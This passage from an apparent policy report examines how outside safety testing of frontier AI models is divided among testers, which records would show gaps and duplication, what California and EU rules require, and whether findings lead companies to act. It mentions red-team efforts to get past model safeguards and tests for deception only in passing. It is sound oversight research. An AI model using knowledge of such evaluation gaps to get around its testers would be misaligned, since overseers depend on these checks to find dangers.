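The main objection to repetition is that skilled testers are scarce. Suppose three independent teams already test a model for cyberattack, nobody tests it for manipulation, and each team has a 30% chance of missing a danger it tests for. A fourth cyber team would cut the chance that everyone misses a cyber danger from 2.7% to 0.8%, or by 1.9 percentage points. If that team tested for manipulation instead, it could cut the chance of missing a manipulation danger from 100% to 30%, or by 70 points. To justify the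 fourth cyber test, the cyber danger would have to matter about 37 times as much as the manipulation danger, counting both likelihood and severity. If half of the cyber teams' misses have a common cause, that figure rises to about 180.

This calculation favours filling gaps over adding similar tests, but it depends on the new team's manipulation test being as good as the existing cyber tests. It also includes only the benefit of detecting danger, but a repeat test may be needed to settle a disputed score or to convince a government that distrusts the developer.

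The maps give better evidence of too little checking than of too much. Few model-benchmark pairs have results from more than one reporter, and most system card evaluations come from the developer. Wasteful duplication may still be common within a risk domain, where benchmarks with different names can be nearly identical. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* also cites evidence that scores on many safety benchmarks closely follow a model's general ability, so these benchmarks could largely be measuring the same thing.

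### Why a domain may be empty

Some domains are empty because the risk is small, which may be sensible. A coverage map rarely records how likely or severe a harm is, so a reader can't tell these domains from neglected ones. One clue is how often a failure would occur in ordinary use. For Claude 3 Haiku, the inputs that Yu and colleagues used imply about 900 failures per 100,000 queries for sexual content, but only about one for self-harm. (The paper prints about 120 for sexual content, which doesn't match its own inputs.) But a low failure rate alone is a poor reason to stop testing, because one bad answer to a suicidal user may do more damage than hundreds of explicit stories.

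Other domains lack a valid test. Apollo Research's *The Evals Gap* (2024) warned that policymakers and companies overestimated how many good safety evaluations existed and underestimated how long new ones take to develop. Researchers have since produced many more, but there are still very few for the robustness of agents.

Existing methods can fill some of the gaps in testing. Rauh and colleagues suggest transcribing speech so that existing text tests can score it, although a transcript loses sarcasm and can't show that a model has imitated someone's voice. For effects on people, they recommend methods that social scientists already use, such as long-term studies and observation of users at work. AI developers may see a domain as untestable because they are unfamiliar with its methods.

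An existing regulator may cover the harm instead, as with fraud in banking. Reuel and colleagues left finished products out of their study partly because sector rules probably apply to them. Such rules only partly justify a gap in testing. A financial regulator can check a bank's lending decisions, but people may also use the same model to advise tenants or screen job applicants, and it may not have been tested for those uses.

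Finally, a test may exist without anyone having a reason to run it or publish the result. The clearest sign of this is that developers used to run such tests or publish the results, as with energy use, or that outsiders still do, as with privacy. If nobody has ever tested a domain, the map alone doesn't show whether the reason is a lack of incentive, a lack of method or a small risk.

### Who could fill each kind of gap

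Thurnherr and colleagues, in a memo for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, offer criteria for deciding who should develop an evaluation. The memo announces nine but numbers eight. Four concern the risk:

- the subject expertise needed;
- the sensitivity of the information;
- the urgency of the test;
- the developer's incentive to prevent the harm.

The other four concern the method:

- the access to the model that it needs;
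- its cost;
- the technical skill it requires;
- how easily others can verify it.

A decision-maker first identifies who can develop the test, then asks which of them would be fastest and sufficiently independent. If the best candidate has a conflict of interest, the decision-maker then asks whether a public body could detect a faulty test.

In the first of the memo's three examples, government institutes should develop tests of whether a model can give detailed instructions for advanced biological weapons, because the work may need classified information and deep access to the model. For tests of help based on public biological knowledge, the memo suggests funding several outside groups and possibly requiring companies to develop tests that others can verify. It suggests the same for cyber misuse when testers can only send prompts to the model.

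These criteria favour grants to several outside groups in a domain with no valid test, such as the robustness of agents, because nobody yet knows which method will work and the research needs little secret information. The earlier calculation implies that the groups should also use different methods, since five grants for variations on one benchmark would leave most of the shared error in place.

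Under the access criterion, the company would evaluate its own energy use and data-worker conditions, but it also has a reason to hide bad results. If a public body required disclosure, an outsider could check the company's report against electricity bills or labour contracts, which would be easier than verifying a complicated test of deception.

A regulator that already covers a harm has the subject expertise but may lack the technical skill and access to test a model. Joint development with an AI institute, one of the memo's four approaches, could supply both. If a risk looks small, it may be best to fund an independent estimate of its size before anyone builds a test. Thurnherr and colleagues admit that research on the scale of AI risks is insufficient and advise public bodies to keep reviewing their decisions as the risks change.

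The criteria have no weights, so two careful people could reach different answers. An urgent test should go to whoever can develop it fastest, which may be the company with the strongest conflict of interest. One way around this is to fund outside testers, as happened with manipulation. The EU's code created demand for tests, and Founders Pledge made grants, including one for a six-month task force at Apart Research, so the testers did not have to rely on the companies for money.

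## Data needed to judge whether coordination works

A funder who pays for manipulation tests can check whether those tests took place. It is much harder to find out whether testers as a whole divide the work better than before, because that requires records of every test in a comparable form. None of the existing maps contains such records, although companies and testers already hold most of the information.

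### A minimum record for each test

Ten data fields would usually be enough to tell useful repeat tests from wasteful ones and to follow a result from the test to the decision it affected.

| Field | Why it matters | Who has it now |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Tests of different versions may not repeat each other | Developer; testers may know only a label |
| Start and end dates | They show who tested first, and whether the result came before release | Tester and developer |
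| Risk subdomain | It places the test in a cell of the map | Tester, though map-makers often have to infer it |
| Tester | Independence and shared blind spots depend on who ran the test | Tester and developer; some system cards omit the name |
| Funder | Money can create conflicts of interest | Tester and funder |
| Access | Someone who can read a model's reasoning may find problems that prompts alone do not reveal | Tester and developer, often under a confidential contract |
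| Method | It separates replication from duplication | Whoever designed the test |
| Effort | It separates a quick check from a long study | Tester for staff time, developer for much of the computing |
| Result, including null results | A map of alarming results alone exaggerates danger and hides work | Tester and developer |
| Decision affected | It shows whether the test changed anything | Developer, sometimes a regulator |

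The exact model version matters because results go out of date. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) argues that a finding about one version of a language model needs a fresh review when the developer deploys an updated one. It also calls for each record to list what the tester left out.

Recording when tests were run can reveal gaps that don't appear in a table showing only whether they were run. Apollo Research argues that tests of a model's final version could not have caught a 2026 incident involving Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

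Maps of AI evaluation need a method field to distinguish repeated work from different tests of the same risk. Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists the outside testers each company used and what they examined. One company's entry names at least nine testers, five of which worked on biological risk. A map without a method field would count four of those five as repeats, but Gray Swan and FAR.AI tried to get past the model's safeguards, while SecureBio ran several kinds of biological evaluation. The American and British government institutes examined both capabilities and safeguards, so they are the most likely pair to have duplicated each other's work, though the descriptions are too short to show whether they did.

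Null results are the most likely to be missing from a map. Suppose 20 teams test a harmless model, and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm. On average, one team will report a danger. If the other 19 publish nothing, the map will show only the test that reported a danger, and a funder may pay for another test without knowing that 19 teams found nothing.

The decision field works best if someone states in it, before the test, which result would change the decision and who would make that decision. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that company safety frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds and clear decision authority. Without either, a company can describe almost any result as consistent with release.

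### What evaluation reports contain

*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a template that covers much of this record. On an audit card, the evaluator describes six features of an evaluation and gives justifications, assumptions and limitations. To see how much of this evaluators already disclose, the researchers scored existing reports on each item from 0 (nothing) to 2 (comprehensive). The scores below come from the first version of the paper, which covers 20 reports from 2023 to 2025. A later version covers 24.

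| Feature | Closest fields in the minimum record | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation scope | Model version, risk subdomain | 1.25 |
| Method | Method | 1.15 |
| Review and communication | – | 1.10 |
| Auditor identity | Tester | 0.75 |
| Access and resources | Access, effort | 0.35 |
| Integrity of the process | Funder, how the tester was chosen | 0.15 |

Readers can therefore usually learn what someone tested and roughly how, but rarely on what terms. Only seven of the 20 reports gave any information about access or resources, and none gave a comprehensive account. Three reports, all from developers, gave some information on integrity, mostly about contracts with the people who supplied human scores for comparison. The seven reports by METR, Apollo Research and the government institutes all scored 0 on integrity, so the problem is not limited to developers.

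No report stated when its results would expire, for example after the model was trained further. None of the six features covers the decision a test affected, so even a complete audit card would leave that field of the record blank.

The scores measure disclosure, so a report could earn a 2 for stating that nobody had reviewed it. They also come from a small, hand-picked set of reports, most published in 2024, before the embedded assessments, which had more detailed publication terms. The order of the features is more reliable than the exact averages.

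Companies describe even their test methods unevenly. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro with STREAM, a reporting standard for chemical and biological benchmarks. These were among the most detailed reports available, yet each included useful details that the other two lacked. For many of the missing details, at least one competitor had already published the equivalent, so companies can evidently publish more than they do. Every Eval Ever has fields for the tester and settings, but contributors can leave them blank.

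### What California and the EU require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and whether third-party evaluators took part, according to the law firm ZwillGen. They can do this in a system card. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services assessments of the risks from using their models internally, which could eventually help fill one of the largest gaps in public maps of AI evaluation.

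The law requires little detail, however. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, the bill set no particular standard for the disclosures. The bill also defined catastrophic risks as those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A developer could comply without stating how many days an outsider spent on a test, and the law would add no information about bias or the treatment of data workers.

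*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains the reasoning behind SB 53. AI changes so quickly that early rules may entrench bad policy, while waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. The law is meant to ease this dilemma by producing evidence. Companies design their own risk management and disclose how it works, and government bodies can verify their claims.

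Verification is the weaker half so far. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the law provides no systematic way to check compliance, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues view the law more favourably but also conclude that California needs to strengthen its evaluation ecosystem. An SB 53 disclosure therefore gives map-makers better evidence of what a company reported than of what it did.

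Companies that sign the EU's code of practice agree to provide a fuller record, but most of it stays private. Before putting a model on the EU market, a company sends the AI Office a report on its evaluation results and methods, and on the access and resources that internal and outside testers had. The company includes any available reports from outside evaluators, or explains why it used none. It has to publish only a summary, and only where that helps to assess or reduce the risks.

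Staufer and colleagues credited the EU with all nine items in their template, and only one of the other 20 frameworks they examined also got all nine. They marked only whether the rules require or recommend disclosing each item, and they read the code's third draft instead of the final text. Their result shows that the EU asked for the right kinds of information, but not whether companies' reports are complete.

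California's disclosures are public, but they may not be detailed enough to distinguish replication from duplication. The AI Office may be able to make that distinction for the models it oversees, but outside researchers cannot check its conclusions. The G7 countries also have a voluntary reporting scheme, the Hiroshima AI Process. Brookings researchers found that it needs a clearer audience and stronger verification.

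### Secrecy, security and cost

Some of this information should stay private. Attackers could use a list of dangers nobody has tested for, or detailed accounts of dangerous capabilities. Companies also have legitimate reasons to hide the existence of an unreleased model. SB 53 allows redactions for trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security.

These reasons apply far more to some fields in a record than to others. The method and result of a weapons test may be dangerous to publish, but the tester's name, its funder and the number of days it worked rarely are. Redacting a whole record because one field is sensitive would remove most of the information needed for coordination and improve security little.

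Lennox and Pittman studied the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects American audit firms and keeps some of its findings confidential. Audit firms had previously reviewed one another, and those peer reviews became narrower once the board's inspections began. The study found that clients did not treat the board's public reports as a useful signal of audit quality. Peer reviews had been informative mainly because they included the kind of information the board does not publish. AI testing has different customers and no comparable inspectorate, but the case suggests that official reporting can displace a more useful public source when some findings are kept secret.

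A confidential register could reduce the conflict. Testers would file the full record with a body that both they and the developers trust, and the public would see only the harmless fields, or totals for each risk domain. The body could also tell two testers that they were planning the same work. It would need to withhold small counts, because a count of one in the "unreleased models" column might reveal the company and its product plans. It would also need strong security, since its files would describe the weaknesses of many models.

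Parts of such a system exist or are planned. California's emergency office will publish anonymized summaries of safety incidents starting in 2027, according to Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*. A companion to the state's new law on verification organizations requires AI auditors to register by 2029, according to Kalkar and colleagues. This would provide a list of testers but not of the tests they run. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits that rely on secure access to non-public information, so that readers who cannot see the evidence know how much confidence the audit supports.

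Testers can also use technical means to share a test without revealing its questions. In *AI Evaluation Authorities*, Chadda, McGregor and colleagues (2024) observe that auditors typically perform an audit once and then discard it instead of running it on similar products. They took an earlier audit of software that finds names in text and made it into a reusable test that reports overall findings but keeps the underlying data hidden. This saves work and stops developers from training on the questions. It would be harder to do for a month-long investigation of deception, because much of the result depends on the investigators' judgement.

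Staufer and colleagues warn that thorough reporting takes time from auditors who have little to spare, especially at small organizations. One interviewee said that resources such as time are often hard to measure in a chaotic situation. The ten fields would take much less time to complete than a full audit card, though. If each record took two hours, the 519 evaluations in the system card study would have required about 1,040 hours, a little over half of one person's working year. That is a small amount of work for a field with a few hundred full-time specialists, although checking the records would take more time.

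### Estimating tests that nobody recorded

Until a register exists, the overlap between two independent catalogues can give a rough estimate of how many tests both have missed. Ecologists use the same method to estimate fish populations. They mark the fish in one catch, release them, and count how many turn up in the next.

The following figures are an illustration and do not come from real catalogues. One catalogue finds 60 tests, another finds 50, and 30 are in both. Together they contain 60 + 50 − 30 = 80 different tests. The second catalogue found 30 of the first one's 60, or half. If it also found half of all tests, its 50 entries imply a total of 100:

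estimated total = 60 × 50 / 30 = 100

An estimated 100 − 80 = 20 tests are therefore in neither catalogue. Because the numbers are so small, the total has a 95% range of roughly 84 to 116 from chance alone, so about 4 to 36 tests could be missing.

The method assumes that a test in one catalogue is no more likely than any other test to appear in the second. In practice, prominent tests appear in both, which makes the estimated total too low. Suppose there are really 120 tests, 30 prominent and 90 obscure.

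| | Actual tests | First catalogue | Second catalogue | In both | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prominent | 30 | 24 | 25 | 20 | 24 × 25 / 20 = 30 |
| Obscure | 90 | 36 | 25 | 10 | 36 × 25 / 10 = 90 |
| All, calculated together | 120 | 60 | 50 | 30 | 60 × 50 / 30 = 100 |

The catalogues look the same as before, but they have missed 40 tests instead of 20. Estimating the two groups separately gives the correct total. A map-maker could approximate this by separating tests in system cards from tests that appear only in academic papers, though real groups will never be as uniform as these.

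Other mistakes make the estimate too high. If two catalogues use different names for the same test, the map-maker may recognize only 25 of the 30 matches, and the estimate rises to 60 × 50 / 25 = 120. The estimate is also too high when the catalogues have different specialities. A list of bias tests and a list of cyber tests will share almost nothing, but that small overlap is poor evidence of how many tests both have missed.

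Comparing two public catalogues cannot reveal tests that neither could have included, such as classified work or results under a strict confidentiality agreement. The estimate of 20 therefore covers only tests that both catalogues could in principle have included. A confidential register would help even if it released only totals, because a researcher could compare its count with the public estimate.

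### Criteria for success

Coordination between testers has several aims that can conflict, so one number cannot measure it.

| Aim | Possible measure | Main fields needed |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer gaps in high-priority domains | Share of priority domains, for each leading model, with at least one adequate test | Model version, subdomain, method, effort |
| Less duplication | Share of total effort spent on repeats that added little | Model version, dates, method, effort, result |
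| Replication where errors are costly | Share of high-stakes results that an independent tester has checked | Tester, funder, access, method |
| Results that reach decisions | Share of serious findings that received a documented response | Result, decision |

Someone has to choose the priority domains before collecting the data. Otherwise a coordinating body could pick whichever domains improved on next year's map and call those the priorities.

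Duplication is better measured by effort than by the number of tests, because ten automatic reruns of a benchmark may take less effort than one unnecessary trial with human volunteers. Deciding which repeats added little will take judgement. A workable rule might be that a repeat is duplication if it used the same method on the same model version and nobody had a particular reason to doubt the first result. Two people could apply the rule separately, without knowing which domains were part of the coordination scheme.

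Testers could meet the second aim perfectly by never checking each other's work, so the third aim needs its own measure. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks companies to embed several evaluation organizations across the main risk areas and let them share where their conclusions differ. These disagreements would help testers decide how much replication to keep. If second testers overturned one in five results on biological risk, dropping those repeats would be reckless. Testers could safely run fewer repeats of a routine benchmark if hundreds of them had changed nothing.

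### Whether results reach decisions

The best evidence on the fourth aim comes from *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026 by Harvard's Belfer Center. The study collected 449 reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organizations from March 2023 to August 2026, and identified 1,120 separate findings about advanced models. It classified 211 of these as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might indicate a credible safety hazard by the standards of the developers' own frameworks.

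Of the 211 findings, 179 met the study's criteria for significant risk. Companies had publicly documented a specific and proportionate response to 25 of these. The other 154 (86.0%) had no such documented response. To count, a response had to be a mitigation, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, that the company explicitly attributed to the finding. Policymakers took up 40 of the 211 findings (19%), but only one case led to binding action.

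This is a serious failure of documentation, but companies may have acted on more than 14% of the findings, because a company that quietly fixed a flaw counts as having no documented response. For example, OpenAI's replacement of an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra after SecureBio's warning would count only if OpenAI itself described the change and credited SecureBio. If companies had quietly acted on half of the 154 findings that have no documented response, the true response rate would be 102 out of 179, or 57%.

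The sample also leaves out findings that evaluators reported only in private. Companies may respond to these more often because they can still change the model before release. On the other hand, a company may credit an outsider for a change it had already planned. A decision field with a date and a short explanation would help with both problems, although the company would still be describing its own motives.

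Null results also affect decisions. A company may release a model because a competent tester looked for a danger and did not find it, but a study of adverse findings will not count that decision. A fuller record would include decisions to release models and the tests the company relied on for each.

The Belfer Center study compared AI evaluators with oversight bodies for food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and recommended formal mechanisms for access, response, remediation, verification and follow-up. A register could include a simple version of these mechanisms, giving the company a fixed period after a serious finding to record that it had fixed the problem, disagreed with the finding, or accepted the risk, with a reason in each case. Even a refusal would be more informative than no response, which is what most findings get now.

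### Why a better map next year would not be proof

If all four measures improve next year, coordination might be responsible, but so might many other changes. In *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, Rubio-Licht (2026) reported in September that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry body to test advanced models before deployment, while public debate about AI safety was intensifying. OpenAI and Anthropic have since brought in embedded evaluators. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Any of these changes could fill cells in a map even if testers didn't coordinate with each other.

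New disclosure rules are especially likely to mislead, because they can improve the map without any change in testing. If catalogues list 80 tests this year and 95 next year, but the estimated total is 100 in both years, testers are disclosing more tests without running more.

If a domain has no tests this year partly by chance, someone will often test it next year without any encouragement. A coordinating body that concentrates on the domains with the fewest tests will therefore seem to succeed even if its work has no effect.

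A baseline is the first thing to collect. It should cover several years, because a single year may be unusual, and the same people should code the old and new tests by the same rules. The baseline will be difficult to reconstruct later, because small evaluators may not keep records of their effort and employees who remember how a decision was made will leave.

Staggered adoption would provide a stronger comparison. A coordinating body might take twelve neglected risk subdomains, choose six by lottery, and start coordinating tests in those six a year before the rest. The effect is the change in the first group minus the change in the second:

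effect = (after − before) with coordination − (after − before) without it

Suppose two subdomains in each group have an adequate test at the start, and after a year five of the coordinated subdomains and four of the others have one. The estimated effect of coordination is (5 − 2) − (4 − 2) = 1 additional subdomain with an adequate test, rather than the three suggested by a before-and-after comparison of the coordinated group alone. With twelve subdomains, chance could easily produce a difference of one, so the scheme would have to run longer or use a finer measure, such as staff-days.

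Because testers are scarce, coordination may move a team from a comparison subdomain to a coordinated one. The first then loses a test and the second gains one, so the formula gives an effect of two even though the total number of tested subdomains has not changed. The evaluation therefore has to report the total for all twelve subdomains as well as the difference between the groups.

The new state laws would make a poor staggered experiment. Illinois's annual outside audits begin in 2028. Connecticut has a pilot programme for up to five verification organizations, and California will designate such organizations but not require developers to use them, as Kalkar and colleagues report. The same few companies sell the same models in all three states, so an audit for Illinois also changes what people in California know about the model. Companies may also prepare years before a law takes effect.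 Comparing companies above and below a law's size threshold would avoid the spillover between states, but large and small developers differ in many other ways.

Plans recorded in advance would give the most direct evidence of whether coordination works. Each tester would file a short plan in the confidential register before starting work, much as medical researchers register clinical trials. If two groups planned the same cyber test and one switched to manipulation after learning of the other, the register would show the change that coordination had caused. It would also expose null results, because someone would ask what had happened to a plan with no later report.

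Groups might register work they never intended to do, either to claim a topic or to look cooperative by later dropping the work. Limiting the register to plans with a named lead, a start date and committed staff or funding could discourage this. Interviews with the testers would still be necessary to learn why a group abandoned a plan, since its grant may have ended or the developer may have withdrawn access.
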